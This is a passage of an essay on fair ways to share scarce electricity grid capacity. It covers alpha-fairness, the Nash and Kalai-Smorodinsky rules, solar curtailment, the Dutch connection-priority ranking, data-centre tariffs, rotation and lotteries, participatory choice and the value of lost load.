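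The most widely used family of curves comes from data networks. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, wanted a compromise between treating users fairly and making full use of the network. They introduced what engineers now call *alpha-fairness*, in which the operator maximizes

*U_α* = Σ*ᵢ uᵢ*^(1−*α*) / (1 − *α*) for *α* ≥ 0 and *α* ≠ 1, or Σ*ᵢ* log *uᵢ* for *α* = 1.

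Setting *α* to 0 gives the plain sum, and as *α* grows without limit, the result approaches maximin. In between, a small extra amount for party *i* counts in proportion to 1/*uᵢ^α*, so if Near has twice as much as Far, the next unit counts 2*^α* times as much in Far. *Fairness in Maximal Covering Location Problems* (2022) calls *α* the "inequality aversion parameter" for this reason.

In the two-district example, one more unit for Far costs Near two. At the best split, a unit must therefore count exactly twice as much in Far as in Near, which means (*n*/*f*)*^α* = 2, or *n*/*f* = 2^(1/*α*):

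| *α* | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 24.9 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 21.9 | 19.1 |
| Without limit | 20 | 20 |

When *α* is below 0.5, the formula would give Near more than 40, but Near has no use for more. The square root corresponds to *α* = 0.5, the highest value at which Far gets only 10, so taking square roots did not change the plan that maximizes the total. As *α* rises above 0.5, the split changes smoothly, without the jump that linear weights produce.

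Choosing *α* is hard. A city council can discuss whether any district should lose more than 40 percent of its power, but few councillors would have a view on whether *α* should be 2 or 3. Sundar and colleagues also say that it is often unclear in advance which value suits an application. Raising *α* doesn't reliably raise measured equality, either. In their load-shedding tests, raising the parameter of a similar family failed to raise the Jain index steadily in about 73 percent of scenarios, and they report that alpha-fairness gave similar results. Because of the Jain index's flaws, this isn't decisive evidence against alpha-fairness, but an operator shouldn't promise the public that a higher *α* will make the cuts look more equal.

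Another compromise follows maximin until doing so takes too much from everyone else, then switches to maximizing the total. A parameter called Δ sets the switching point, and the survey *Operational Research* (2023) suggests that Δ may have a practical interpretation that *α* lacks. According to *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021), the operations researchers Chen and Hooker replaced the maximin part with a lexicographic comparison so that people just above the bottom would also count.

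### Proportional fairness

One value of *α* has arguments of its own. At *α* = 1 the operator maximizes the sum of the logarithms of what the parties receive, which is the same as maximizing the product *u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u_N*. This is *proportional fairness*, also known as the Nash rule. Frank Kelly, the mathematician who proposed it for data networks, defined it by percentages. An allocation *x* is proportionally fair if, for every other feasible allocation *y*,

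Σ*ᵢ* (*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*) / *xᵢ* ≤ 0.

In words, no change produces percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. If the operator moves from 40 and 10 to 30 and 15, Near loses 25 percent and Far gains 50 percent, so it should make the change. It should also move from 20 and 20 to 30 and 15, because Near gains 50 percent and Far loses 25 percent. From 30 and 15, any move along the edge gives one district a percentage gain equal to the other's percentage loss, so the operator has no reason to go further.

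Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, had already reached the same rule while asking what two rational people should expect from a bargain. He measured each person's gain from what they would get without a deal, and his argument rests on four conditions:

- No other available deal would be better for both.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Measuring either person's gain in different units makes no difference.
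- Removing options that the two would not have chosen anyway leaves the answer the same.

We can work through the full proof using the two-district example. We first ignore that Near wants only 40 units, and measure Near's power in parcels of 30 and Far's in parcels of 15. If Near gets *a* parcels and Far gets *b*, the capacity limit *n* + 2*f* ≤ 60 becomes *a* + *b* ≤ 2. The two districts' positions are now interchangeable, so each gets one parcel, which is 30 units for Near and 15 for Far. Restoring Near's limit of 40 removes only splits that we had not chosen, so the answer stays the same.

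The condition about units lets an operator apply the rule without knowing whether a unit is worth more in Near or in Far, which is a large advantage when nobody can compare losses in different places. But the bargaining story is weaker as a moral argument than it looks. Nash assumed two people of equal bargaining skill, either of whom could refuse to cooperate, whereas residents of Far usually can't veto the operator's plan. The conditions therefore have to be appealing as standards of fairness in their own right. Most of them are, but the last one is controversial.

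Kelly's work also offers a practical argument for proportional fairness. In a common method of controlling data traffic, each sender raises its rate in steady steps and cuts it by a proportion when it detects congestion. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, extended such schemes to large networks and proved that the rates settle at a proportionally fair optimum, so nobody has to compute the whole allocation centrally. Mo and Walrand point out that reaching maximin, by contrast, requires information from across the network, and that most methods for doing so require the network and its users to exchange messages.

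The rule also has a simple interpretation in terms of prices. Suppose each district gets 30 tokens to spend on capacity, and the price adjusts until the districts buy exactly 60 units. At the resulting price of 1 token per unit, each district buys 30 units of capacity, which deliver 30 units of power in Near but 15 in Far. Proportional fairness thus gives the two districts equal shares of the scarce capacity. Whether that counts as equal treatment depends on who should bear the power lost to distance. Equal capacity seems about right if people in Far chose a remote plot because it was cheap, but they have a good case for equal power if the utility put their substation in the wrong place.

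Engineers who design data networks have the same dispute. In Mo and Walrand's example, one connection crosses two busy links, and each link also carries one shorter connection. If each link can carry 1 unit, maximin gives every connection half a unit. Proportional fairness gives the long connection a third of a unit and the short ones two thirds each, because the long one uses capacity on both links. Mo and Walrand call the right answer "a matter of controversy".

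Hall and colleagues list Internet traffic among the large-scale engineering uses of proportional fairness, and *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) adds the timing of traffic signals. Operators can adjust proportional fairness for population or priority by putting exponents on the factors in the product. If Far had twice as many people, the operator could maximize *n* × *f*², which gives 20 and 20. An exponent of 3 gives Near 15 and Far 22.5. With this method, a slightly higher weight produces a slightly larger share, as people usually expect.

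The rule can fail when the operator can only switch large blocks. Suppose it could supply either of two districts, but not both. Whichever it chose, changing to the other would make one district lose 100 percent and give the other an infinite percentage gain, so neither choice is proportionally fair. The product is zero either way, so it can't be used to choose between them. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* notes that a proportionally fair solution might not exist. Nash avoided this problem by allowing bargains that leave the outcome to chance, such as a coin toss. A utility could do something similar by supplying the districts in turn.

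### The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule

A serious objection to the Nash rule is that improving the network can make someone worse off. Suppose two homes on the same street, A and B, want to export solar power. Either can send 10 kilowatts if the other sends none, both can send 7.5, or they can mix these options. The Nash rule picks 7.5 each. The utility then upgrades the line so that A can send 10 while B sends 7, which also allows new mixtures. The largest product of the two allowances rises from 56.25 to 70, so the Nash rule now picks 10 for A and 7 for B. The upgrade has lowered B's allowance, even though it could have raised both homes to about 7.7.

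Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that prevents this. As Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, explains, they dropped the condition about removing unchosen options and replaced it with one about adding new ones. If the options expand while the most that each party could get separately stays the same, neither party may end up with less. Together with Nash's other three conditions, this leaves only one rule for two parties. Each gets the same fraction *λ* of the distance from its fallback *uᵢ*⁰ to its best case *uᵢ*ᵐᵃˣ, and the operator makes that fraction as large as possible:

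(*uᵢ* − *uᵢ*⁰) / (*uᵢ*ᵐᵃˣ − *uᵢ*⁰) = *λ* for every party *i*.

In the two-district example the fallback is zero, Near's best case is 40 and Far's is 30. Giving each district a fraction *λ* of its best case uses 40*λ* + 2 × 30*λ* = 100*λ* units of capacity, so *λ* is 0.6, and Near gets 24 while Far gets 18. *Operational Research* describes the rule as a kind of normalised maximin, because the operator helps whoever has the lowest fraction. Equivalently, each district gives up the same 40 percent of its best case. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* connects these equal concessions with the philosopher David Gauthier, who based morality on what rational people could agree to.

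The rule also limits the sacrifice that maximin can require. If Far needed 10 units of capacity per unit delivered, its best case would be 6, and it would get 3.6 while Near still got 24. Whether this is a strength depends again on who should bear the burden of distance. A Far resident could fairly ask why a bad line should lower the standard their share is measured against.

A more practical weakness is that the result depends on how much each party could use. If Near wanted 60 units instead of 40, the rule would give it 30 and cut Far from 18 to 15. The Nash rule gives Near 30 and Far 15 in both cases. Kalai and Smorodinsky's condition doesn't protect Far here, because Near's best case has changed. Near therefore has a reason to exaggerate its demand, and the operator needs a way to check that demand.

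With more than two parties, holding everyone to the same fraction can also waste capacity. If a third district had its own line with plenty of room, limiting it to 60 percent would be pointless. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) develops an extension for larger groups that, like leximin, raises the lowest fraction first, then the next lowest, and so on.

The fallback can matter as much as the rule. If Far were sure of 10 units before the sharing began, the Nash rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would both give 20 and 20, as maximin does.

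### Sharing solar cuts on one street

Rooftop solar is a good test of these rules because homes at the far end of a line typically bear more of the cuts to solar output, as *Computation of Price Signals for Controlling Flexible Prosumers in Distribution Grids* (2026) notes. *Large-Scale Processing and Validation of Grid Data* (2025) adds that early buyers of panels, such as wealthy households, may use up the line's capacity before their neighbours can connect.

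Matt and colleagues took four existing schemes for sharing out the cuts, which look like rival ideas of fairness, and showed that all four are the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule with different fallbacks and best cases. An example with two neighbouring homes shows how much these reference points matter. Home A could generate 10 kilowatts and is using 1. Home B could generate 6 and is using 3. The street can send out only 4 kilowatts in total, so the homes, which use 4 between them, may generate 8 together.

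| What the scheme equalizes | Fallback | Best case | A generates | B generates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of possible generation | Zero | Everything the panels could produce | 5 | 3 |
| Fraction of surplus exported | The home's own use | Everything the panels could produce | 4 | 4 |
| Kilowatts exported | The home's own use | Own use plus a standard export allowance | 3 | 5 |
| Kilowatts cut | Possible generation minus a standard cut | Everything the panels could produce | 6 | 2 |

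A's allowance ranges from 3 to 6 kilowatts and B's from 2 to 5, although every row follows the same rule. The schemes that share out exports let a home use its own solar power before anyone's exports count. Equal cuts don't guarantee this, so B has to turn its panels down to 2 kilowatts and buy another kilowatt from the grid. Equal cuts also work only if the grid is safe when everyone takes the standard cut, which Matt and colleagues note is not always true.

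They favour the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule partly because the operator can apply it without knowing what a kilowatt is worth to each household. They also want to encourage investment, which the Nash rule could discourage because an upgrade meant to help a household could shrink that household's allowance. This concern is still theoretical because they did not simulate an upgrade.

They simulated one day on a low-voltage network in the Swiss municipality of Walenstadt, with six buses and five customers who have solar panels. The panel sizes and demand levels came from real data, but the daily patterns were artificial. The voltage where the street joins the wider grid was already 4.6 percent above nominal, close to the 5 percent limit, which left little room for solar exports. At noon, the plan with the least total curtailment cut customers very unequally, depending on their electrical distance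 from the substation. The Nash rule, applied to exports, also produced unequal cuts that depended on distance. Each of the four Kalai-Smorodinsky schemes equalized what it was designed to equalize.

Those four schemes succeed by definition, so the result for the Nash rule is more informative. The rule still penalizes houses at the end of the line, though a utility might well expect otherwise from its other name, proportional fairness. It does so for the same reason that Far gets 15 units and Near gets 30. If a kilowatt from the last house raises the critical voltage twice as much as a kilowatt from the first, maximizing the product lets the last house export about half as much.

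*Fairness for distribution network hosting capacity* (Rubbers, Kerckhove and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules for deciding how much solar each home may install, using local power lines of different sizes and shapes. The best balance between total capacity and equal opportunity came from capping each home's installation and from what the paper calls bargaining. According to *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, that term often means a weighted compromise between the total and equality in this field, not necessarily Nash's product. The shape of the line significantly affected how fair the results were, so a utility can't assume that a rule that works well on one street will work well on another.

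## Equal terms, prior rights and decisions by those affected

The Nash rule and the alternatives to it rank outcomes by how much each party gets. People in Far might have other complaints. They may pay more than Near for the same unit, have been connected first, lose power in every shortage while a neighbour never does, or not have been consulted. None of these complaints is about the size of Far's share, so a formula that uses only the shares can't account for them.

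### The same terms for everyone

English common law long required innkeepers and carriers to serve anyone who would pay a reasonable charge, and lawmakers later imposed similar duties on railways and utilities. The New York Public Service Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026) cites a state law that requires a utility to supply any building within 100 feet of its line once the owner applies and pays.

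The first argument for equal terms is that customers can't switch to another network. Planners decided where the lines would run, and a resident of Far can reasonably ask why that decision should double her price. A uniform tariff also makes it harder for an operator to favour a district with good political connections.

In the two-district example, locational prices of 0.5 in Near and 1 in Far raised 30 on the 50 units delivered. A uniform price of 0.6 would raise the same amount, but customers in Near would pay 24 instead of 20, and those in Far 6 instead of 10. Because a unit is worth 1 to everyone, people in Far would want all 40 units at 0.6 but could get only 10, and the uniform price doesn't determine who goes without. It also removes the extra reward for installing a battery in Far. People have raised the same objection to Britain's single national price.

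"Equal terms" could instead mean equal service, which brings back the split of 20 and 20 and the loss to Near. The law usually requires only that operators not treat similar customers differently without good reason. Guidance from the European Commission (2025) says national rules for grid connections should be non-discriminatory and transparent. That still leaves open which differences between customers justify different treatment.

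### Guarantees and seniority

Another view is that some people have *claims*: the operator owes them something in particular. The simplest claim is to a guaranteed minimum. If each district must get at least 15 units, an operator that maximizes the total within that constraint delivers 30 to Near and 15 to Far. Each further unit guaranteed to Far takes two from Near, and the operator can't guarantee both districts more than 20. A utility that sets its guarantee in an ordinary year may be unable to meet it in a bad one.

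Giving a patient's ventilator a large welfare weight doesn't guarantee it power. If a unit of power counts for 100 when it goes to the ventilator and 1 when it goes to anyone else, 101 homes that each want a unit for their lights outweigh the ventilator. Someone who thinks the patient has a claim to stay alive will say that no number of lit homes should outweigh it.

A different kind of claim rests on who used the resource first. Miners in the California gold rush divided up streams by date of first use, and the state's supreme court upheld the practice in *Irwin v. Phillips* (1855). Under *prior appropriation*, which now governs much of the water in the western United States, the user with the earliest right takes their full amount before the next gets any. This protects people who built a farm around a water supply from losing it to later arrivals. Officials can also apply the rule without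 comparing anyone's welfare, because they need only the date and amount of each right.

Seniority can be very inefficient. If Far holds the senior right in the example, it takes all the capacity and receives 30 units, while Near gets none. The standard reply is that Far can sell capacity to Near. Such a sale puts the capacity to its best use, but whoever came first keeps the advantage. Forty units of capacity are worth 20 to Far and 40 to Near, so both gain at a price of 30. Near then receives 40 units and Far receives 10, the largest possible total. Counting the money, however, Far ends up with 40 and Near with 10. If Near had been senior, it would have had 40 and Far 10 without a sale.

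That matters most where people gained their place in line by pushing others out. Settlers took water from western rivers on which Native American tribes already depended. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the Supreme Court held that creating a reservation also reserved water for it, which makes many tribal rights older than those of nearby farms. A defender of seniority can argue that this corrects the dates and keeps the rule. But a tribe with an older right may still not get the water. In 2023 the court held that an 1868 treaty did not oblige the federal government to take active steps to secure water for the Navajo Nation. Correcting the dates also doesn't help a family that moved to Far last year, which is last in line even though nobody wronged it.

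### How the Dutch reordered their queue

The Netherlands used to allocate grid capacity by date of application, as the country's Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) explains. The order hardly mattered while capacity was plentiful. By the end of June 2026, almost 15,500 requests were on the regional operators' waiting lists, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wachtlijsten stroomaansluiting bedrijven lopen op* (2026).

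Officials were slow to give up the old rule. In the 2021–22 session a minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that any alternative to first come, first served had to respect non-discrimination. ACM went ahead in April 2024 with a ranking by social value. ACM's *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt van 12 april 2024* (2024) sets out the original order, and Wolbers (2026), in *Warmte en prioriteringskader*, a presentation for the regulator, describes the version in force since 31 December 2025:

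| Rank | Category | 2024 version | Changes in the current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Congestion softeners | Projects that leave more capacity for others, such as some batteries | Same category |
| 2 | Security | Police, armed forces, courts, prisons, urgent medical care, water management | Adds family doctors, the blood supply, electricity networks and emergency telecoms; drinking water moves up from rank 3 |
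| 3 | Basic needs | Drinking water, schools, housing, heating, gas networks | Adds public transport, waste collection and telecoms |
| None | Everyone else | By date of application | Still no priority |

A higher category goes first however many people are waiting below it. The total benefit can justify the place given to congestion softeners, since connecting them makes room for others. A firm can also use this category to move up. NL Times' *Sustainable Utrecht office gains priority grid link amid congestion* (2026) reports that a renovated office in Utrecht is getting a priority connection by installing gas generators that ease congestion. A school further down the queue loses nothing if the generators free more capacity than the office uses, though people who expected a social ranking to favour schools over offices may find the result odd.

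The 2024 decision also tried to stop applicants from claiming priority they didn't deserve. Those in the security and basic-needs categories had to explain why they needed the capacity and show that they would start soon. Anyone who submitted false evidence would lose the capacity, though they could apply again. If more than 25 percent of the requests an operator received over three months asked for priority, the operator had to tell ACM and could agree to suspend the scheme. This was sensible, because priority helps applicants little once most of them have it.

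In March 2025 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal annulled ACM's priority scheme for electricity transport capacity, but left it in force until 1 January 2026 at the latest. De Vlam (2025), whose firm represented the train operator NS on the winning side, summarizes the ruling in *CBb Rejects The ACM's Priority Scheme For Electricity Transport Capacity*. ACM had based its list on a European regulation about gas shortages. The tribunal held that ACM should have weighed a wider range of interests itself, including arguments from public transport, telecoms, family doctors and data centres. It accepted that ACM could set a ranking, but objected to how ACM had prepared and justified this one.

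ACM received over a hundred responses to its new draft and kept the three categories. It now asks whether a lack of capacity would seriously threaten national security, key public services or the functioning of society, and whether there is a realistic alternative elsewhere in the European Union (ACM). Public transport and telecoms gained priority. Data centres are not on Wolbers' list.

ACM put housing ahead of ordinary businesses, but within the security and basic-needs categories the order is still first come, first served, so housing developers compete with one another. On 1 July 2026 households joined the same queue as large users, after years of getting their capacity automatically (Municipality of Geldrop-Mierlo's *New rules for allocating transmission capacity*). In the month before, operators received five times as many requests as a year earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vlak voor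 ingaan nieuwe regels piek in aanvragen netaansluiting* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Geen plek op stroomnet voor honderdduizenden nieuwbouwwoningen* (2026) reports that developers applied en masse to stay off the waiting list. The requests covered about 600,000 homes planned for the next three years, and the grid had no room for almost half of them.

Local governments have had trouble securing electricity capacity for homes that haven't been built yet. Municipalities worried about the end of operators' practice of reserving capacity for future small users, according to the parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Flach* (Flach, 2025). Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Grote stroomaanvraag provincies voor woningbouw afgewezen* (2026) reports that in July operators rejected a joint request from the provinces of Utrecht and Zuid-Holland for electricity for new housing. Small and medium-sized firms complain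 that the priority ranking puts pressure on them (Brainport Eindhoven's *New network prioritisation puts pressure on SMEs*, 2026).

The national ranking only compares applicants who need the same scarce capacity. From January 2027, new requests in all or part of sixteen municipalities around Doetinchem will go on a waiting list, and the restriction will last at least until July (Gelderland Magazine's *Netcongestie Gelderland* (2026)). A school there may have to wait while a shop in an uncongested town gets its connection, and the ranking can't prevent this.

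The ranking also leaves existing customers alone, and their privileges bothered many of the people interviewed for *Adapting to limited grid capacity* (de Winkel, Lukszo and colleagues, 2025). *Adapting to limited grid capacity* draws on interviews with 16 people in 2023, before the ranking took effect, and identifies 13 perceived injustices. All 16 thought first come, first served was unjust when capacity was scarce. Some described companies asking for a lot of capacity just to hold a place in the queue. Most also objected to reliability standards that protect connected customers at the expense of people still waiting. One participant, from a property developer, said the grid was very reliable, but "only for the happy few that already have a grid connection".

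The interviewees worked for network operators, energy firms, research institutes and similar bodies, and all had at least three years in the sector. They were well placed to notice how the rules work, but they can't tell us what most households think. De Winkel and colleagues don't claim that every perceived injustice is real. Existing customers could reply, as a senior water user would, that they bought machines and heat pumps on the understanding that the power would stay on. That reply is weaker for unused capacity. Some customers hold on to spare capacity because they fear they won't get it back when they need it, so people on the waiting list have to wait longer.

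### Data centres and the customers already there

In February 2026 New York's utility regulator opened a proceeding on how to connect very large electricity users. According to its order, the state's connection queue held 11.9 gigawatts of planned large projects, and more than 8.3 gigawatts of new demand had joined in 2025, though some requests may be speculative or duplicates. The regulator wants data centres to pay the costs they impose, a principle it calls "beneficiary pays".

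The principle is easy to apply to a substation that only one data centre uses, but harder to apply to shared power. Some New York towns get an allotment of cheap hydropower, and when they use it up, their utilities buy more expensive power and spread the cost over all customers. In 2018 the commission approved special rates for data centres and cryptocurrency miners to protect the other customers.

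Suppose such a town uses 100 megawatt-hours of hydropower at $20 each, and a data centre asks for another 100, which the utility must buy at $60 each. On equal terms everyone pays $40, so the residents' bills double. If the data centre pays $60, their bills stay the same. The utility would save $60 if either a resident or the data centre used one megawatt-hour less, so the extra cost is attributed to the data centre only because it came last. Residents who want it to pay $60 are therefore claiming seniority, unless they can show that the hydropower was meant for them in particular.

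They may well be right to make it, and the utility can honour it without hiding the cost of power from them. It could charge everyone $60 per megawatt-hour and pay the residents a fixed refund of $4,000, which is $40 for each of the 100 megawatt-hours they used before. Their total bill would stay at $2,000 if they used the same amount, and anyone who used less would save $60 for each megawatt-hour they cut.

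The commission is also considering extra requirements for data centres, such as bringing their own generation or storage, reducing use when the grid is short of power, or signing long contracts. It notes that data centres often create fewer jobs than other industries. Someone who believes in equal terms would object that a utility has no reason to care what customers do with the power, as long as they pay what it costs. The commission's staff have until February 2027 to publish recommendations.

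Governments disagree about whether data centres should get priority for grid connections. The British government wants faster connections for strategic projects and mentions AI Growth Zones, areas it has chosen for data centres, alongside vehicle charging hubs and electrified factories (UK Government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*). The same data centre could move up the connection queue in Britain, face extra conditions in New York and have no priority in the Netherlands.

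### Taking turns and drawing lots

The philosopher John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that a lottery can be the fairest way to choose when several people have equal claims and there isn't enough for all of them. For Broome, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, giving it to one leaves the other's claim unsatisfied, while giving it to neither treats them equally but wastes it. A lottery gives both an equal chance, which Broome saw as a partial substitute for the thing itself.

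This puts Broome at odds with Harsanyi. If giving the last unit to either of two homes would do equal good, then on Harsanyi's view tossing a coin is no better than simply picking one. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives the other home a fair chance. A follower of Harsanyi can still recommend the coin toss as a safeguard against favouritism. That is a good practical reason, but it wouldn't satisfy a household that an unbiased computer had picked to lose every time.

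Rolling blackouts use turns instead of chance. Suppose Near and Far each have four feeders, each feeder serves ten homes, and the operator can only switch whole feeders. The plan with the largest total supplies all four feeders in Near and one in Far. The operator can take turns supplying Far's four feeders, so that every home there has power a quarter of the time. The total stays the same, so even a strict utilitarian has no reason to refuse.

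If the operator rotates power across both districts so that every home has it half the time, it must supply two feeders in each district at a time, and total deliveries fall from 50 units to 40. Giving the districts equal capacity instead would supply Near's homes 75 percent of the time and Far's 37.5 percent. Neither rotation nor a lottery with the same odds can settle who should bear the shortfall caused by distance.

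Taking turns works only if the operator keeps a record. If a shortage ends after two feeders have lost power, the next shortage should start with the third feeder, even if it comes a year later. Turns of equal length can still cause unequal losses, since an hour without power is worse on a hot evening than at night. Broome's account allows some claims to be stronger than others, and he accepted that other reasons can outweigh fairness. Few people would include a home with a ventilator in a draw. But when the operator exempts that home's feeder, the neighbours on the same line also keep their power, and everyone else's turn comes sooner.

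### Letting the people affected choose

Another response to this disagreement is to let the people who will live with the rule choose it. They know which hours without power would hurt most, and they may accept a loss more readily under a rule they helped to write. An employee of a Dutch network operator told de Winkel and colleagues that the company could ask customers whether they would accept more interruptions in exchange for a 20 percent discount on their connection, but never did.

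Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried something like this in *WeBuildAI* (2019), with a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to local organizations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a small model of their own priorities, for instance by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For each donation, every person's model ranked the recipients, and the software combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives more points to higher-ranked recipients. Participants felt that the models represented their views. Lee and colleagues found that this approach made the process seem fairer, improved the distribution of food, and exposed inconsistencies in the staff's own decisions.

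Near and Far compete for the same power, unlike a charity's supporters, who share a purpose. Suppose the two districts' residents vote on three splits, with Near's share listed first: 40 and 10, 30 and 15, and 20 and 20. A first choice earns 2 points and a second choice earns 1. If Near has *N* voters, Far has *F*, and everyone votes for their own district, the splits score 2*N*, *N* + *F* and 2*F*. If Near has more voters, 40 and 10 wins, as it would under simple majority voting. The compromise of 30 and 15 never wins outright.

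Far could ask for a guaranteed minimum before the vote, but that claim would then settle part of what the vote was supposed to decide. Requiring both districts to agree would protect Far from being outvoted, but it would also let whichever district does better under the current rule block any change. A more promising idea is to give each side its way in proportion to its votes, so that a district with a quarter of the voters decides on a quarter of the evenings. People could also choose a rule before they know who will be short. This works best when shortages move from place to place, and badly when everyone already knows which district is at the end of the line.

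Later research also suggests that people's answers are less stable than they seemed. In ten sessions over two weeks, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions about which patient should get a kidney (*On the Stability of Moral Preferences*). On the controversial cases, participants changed their answers around 10 to 18 percent of the time. An operator that surveys residents only once may therefore base a rule that lasts for years on answers some residents would soon change.

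Whoever designs the vote also makes many decisions before anyone votes. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any of the Choices?*, used the example of school places to argue that collecting preferences over limited options can hold back social justice, and called for more expressive forms of participation. *The power of assumptions*, a review of software used to request changes in electricity users' consumption or output, makes the related point that the software's designers decide whose burdens count, and over what period, before they choose any rule for sharing them.

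Who takes part also matters. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) describes a project that brought questions of justice into planning for gas-free heating in a Utrecht neighbourhood that the researchers call relatively privileged. A rule that suits such a neighbourhood may not suit people elsewhere on the same grid. The future residents of the 600,000 planned Dutch homes can't take part, and the developers and municipalities that currently apply on their behalf have interests of their own.

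## Can losses in different places be compared?

Whoever chooses the rule, someone still has to judge how large each loss is. Anyone who would rather give Near 40 units and Far 10 than give each 20 must believe that the extra 20 units help Near more than the missing 10 hurt Far. Robbins denied that anyone could show this scientifically. Later theorists asked the narrower question of which aggregation rules an operator can use consistently if it can make only some comparisons between people.

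### What each kind of comparison allows

Hall and colleagues build on answers that Amartya Sen, Kevin Roberts, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers worked out from 1970 onwards. They begin with three axioms:

- If everyone loses less under one plan than under another, it ranks higher.
- The ranking of two plans depends only on what people lose under those two plans.
- Very small changes in people's losses never cause a jump in how good a plan looks.

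The second axiom is the easiest to break by accident. Suppose an operator divides each home's loss by the difference between that home's largest and smallest losses across the plans, then adds up the results. Two homes lose power for 2 and 4 hours under plan A, 4 and 2 under plan B, and 3 each under plan C. A and B tie. Engineers then correct their estimate for plan C to 1 and 8 hours. This changes the divisors, so A now has a lower total than B, 1.33 against 1.67, although the losses under A and B are the same as before. Anyone who can add a bad plan to the list could use this to change the winner.

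Together, the axioms imply that a single formula, applied to the list of everyone's losses, ranks all the plans. Nothing else, such as who connected first, affects the ranking. A senior water user could fairly object to this, although Hall and colleagues let the operator give more weight to people with special entitlements.

The choice of formula depends on what the operator can compare. To test whether a rule relies on a comparison, the operator can change the figures in a way that wouldn't matter if the comparison were meaningless, and see whether the rule picks a different plan. In the two-district example, each unit was worth 1 to whoever got it. If nobody can tell how a unit in Far compares with a unit in Near, the operator could just as well multiply all of Far's figures by 3. The plan with the largest total would then change from 40 units for Near and 10 for Far to none for Near and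 30 for Far, so adding up relies on a comparison that nobody can make. The plan with the largest product would still be 30 for Near and 15 for Far, because tripling Far's figures triples the product for every plan.

Suppose instead that Far's homes have batteries worth 10 units, which the operator doesn't know about. The largest total is still at 40 and 10, since the batteries add the same amount to every plan. An operator following maximin would choose 20 and 20, but if it had counted the batteries, it would have chosen about 27 for Near and 17 for Far. To follow maximin, the operator needs to know which district is worse off overall, but not by how much. If it replaces every figure with its logarithm, the district that was behind is still behind, so the operator still chooses 20 and 20. The largest total, however, moves to 30 and 15.

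| What the operator can compare across places | Example of a meaningful statement | Rule | Near, Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses only | "A lost unit hurts Far twice as much as Near" | Weighted sum | 40, 10 with equal weights |
| Levels only | "Far is worse off than Near" | Maximin | 20, 20 |
| Neither | "Near loses twice as much under plan A as under plan B" | Nash rule | 30, 15 |
| Both | Either of the first two | Average, adjusted for inequality | 40, 10 or 20, 20 |

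Two of these rules need an extra assumption. If the operator can compare only levels, the axioms and equal treatment also permit a rule based only on the best-off party, or only on the one in the middle. Only maximin remains once the operator adds the condition that Hall and colleagues use to protect the worse off.

If the operator can't compare losses in different places at all, only dictatorship satisfies the axioms, meaning that the operator always does what suits one particular party. Requiring equal treatment rules out dictatorship too, so no rule is left. The usual solution is to relax the second axiom and let the ranking depend on one fixed benchmark, such as no service at all, which leads to the Nash rule.

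In the last row, one permitted formula scores a plan by its average minus some fraction of the gap between the average and the worst-off party. With two districts, a plan that gives them 40 and 10 scores higher than one that gives them 20 each if the fraction is below one third, and lower if it is above.

Shilov and colleagues apply the Nash rule to irrigation. Farmers grow different crops on different soils, and a regulator can't check what another litre is worth to each of them. Suppose one farmer holds twice the water rights of another and there are 60 units to share. The operator uses the rights as exponents, maximizes *x*₁² × *x*₂, and delivers 40 units to the first farmer and 20 to the second, whatever their crops are worth. Water authorities in many countries already share water in proportion to rights, and the Nash rule gives them a reason to do so even when they don't know anyone's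 profits.

The theorem doesn't determine which comparisons are legitimate. Shilov and colleagues describe long-distance and short-distance commuters who share the last stretch of road into a city, where one lane is faster. A planner could treat a minute as the same loss for everyone because everyone has 24 hours in a day. Minimizing total delay then doesn't settle who gets the fast lane, and a planner who also compares levels of loss might give it to the long-distance drivers because they have already lost more time. Another planner could refuse to compare at all, because the long-distance drivers may have accepted a longer drive in return for a bigger house. These planners, including the one who refuses to compare, could agree on every measured delay and still give different answers to the moral question of which differences between people should count.

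### The value of lost load

Operators who want to add up losses usually convert them to money. The *value of lost load* is the money lost for each unit of electricity that customers wanted and didn't get. Hardly anyone buys reliability by the hour, so researchers mostly rely on surveys. They ask people to choose between options such as a lower bill with more power cuts and a higher bill with fewer, and use the answers to work out how much money would make up for a cut. They then divide that amount by the electricity the household would have used during the cut. If a household would want £10 to accept a cut during which it would have used half a kilowatt-hour, its value of lost load is £20 per kilowatt-hour.

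NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, published by the network companies' association, gives the latest British figure as £23,271 a megawatt-hour, or about £23 a kilowatt-hour. People now want less compensation for a short power cut than they did in 2011, but they also use less electricity. These changes cancelled out, leaving the figure almost the same as a 2011 estimate adjusted for inflation. NERA suggests several reasons for the lower compensation, including battery-powered devices, better internet access and pressure on household budgets. If budgets are part of the reason, the measured loss shrank partly because people had less money to spare.

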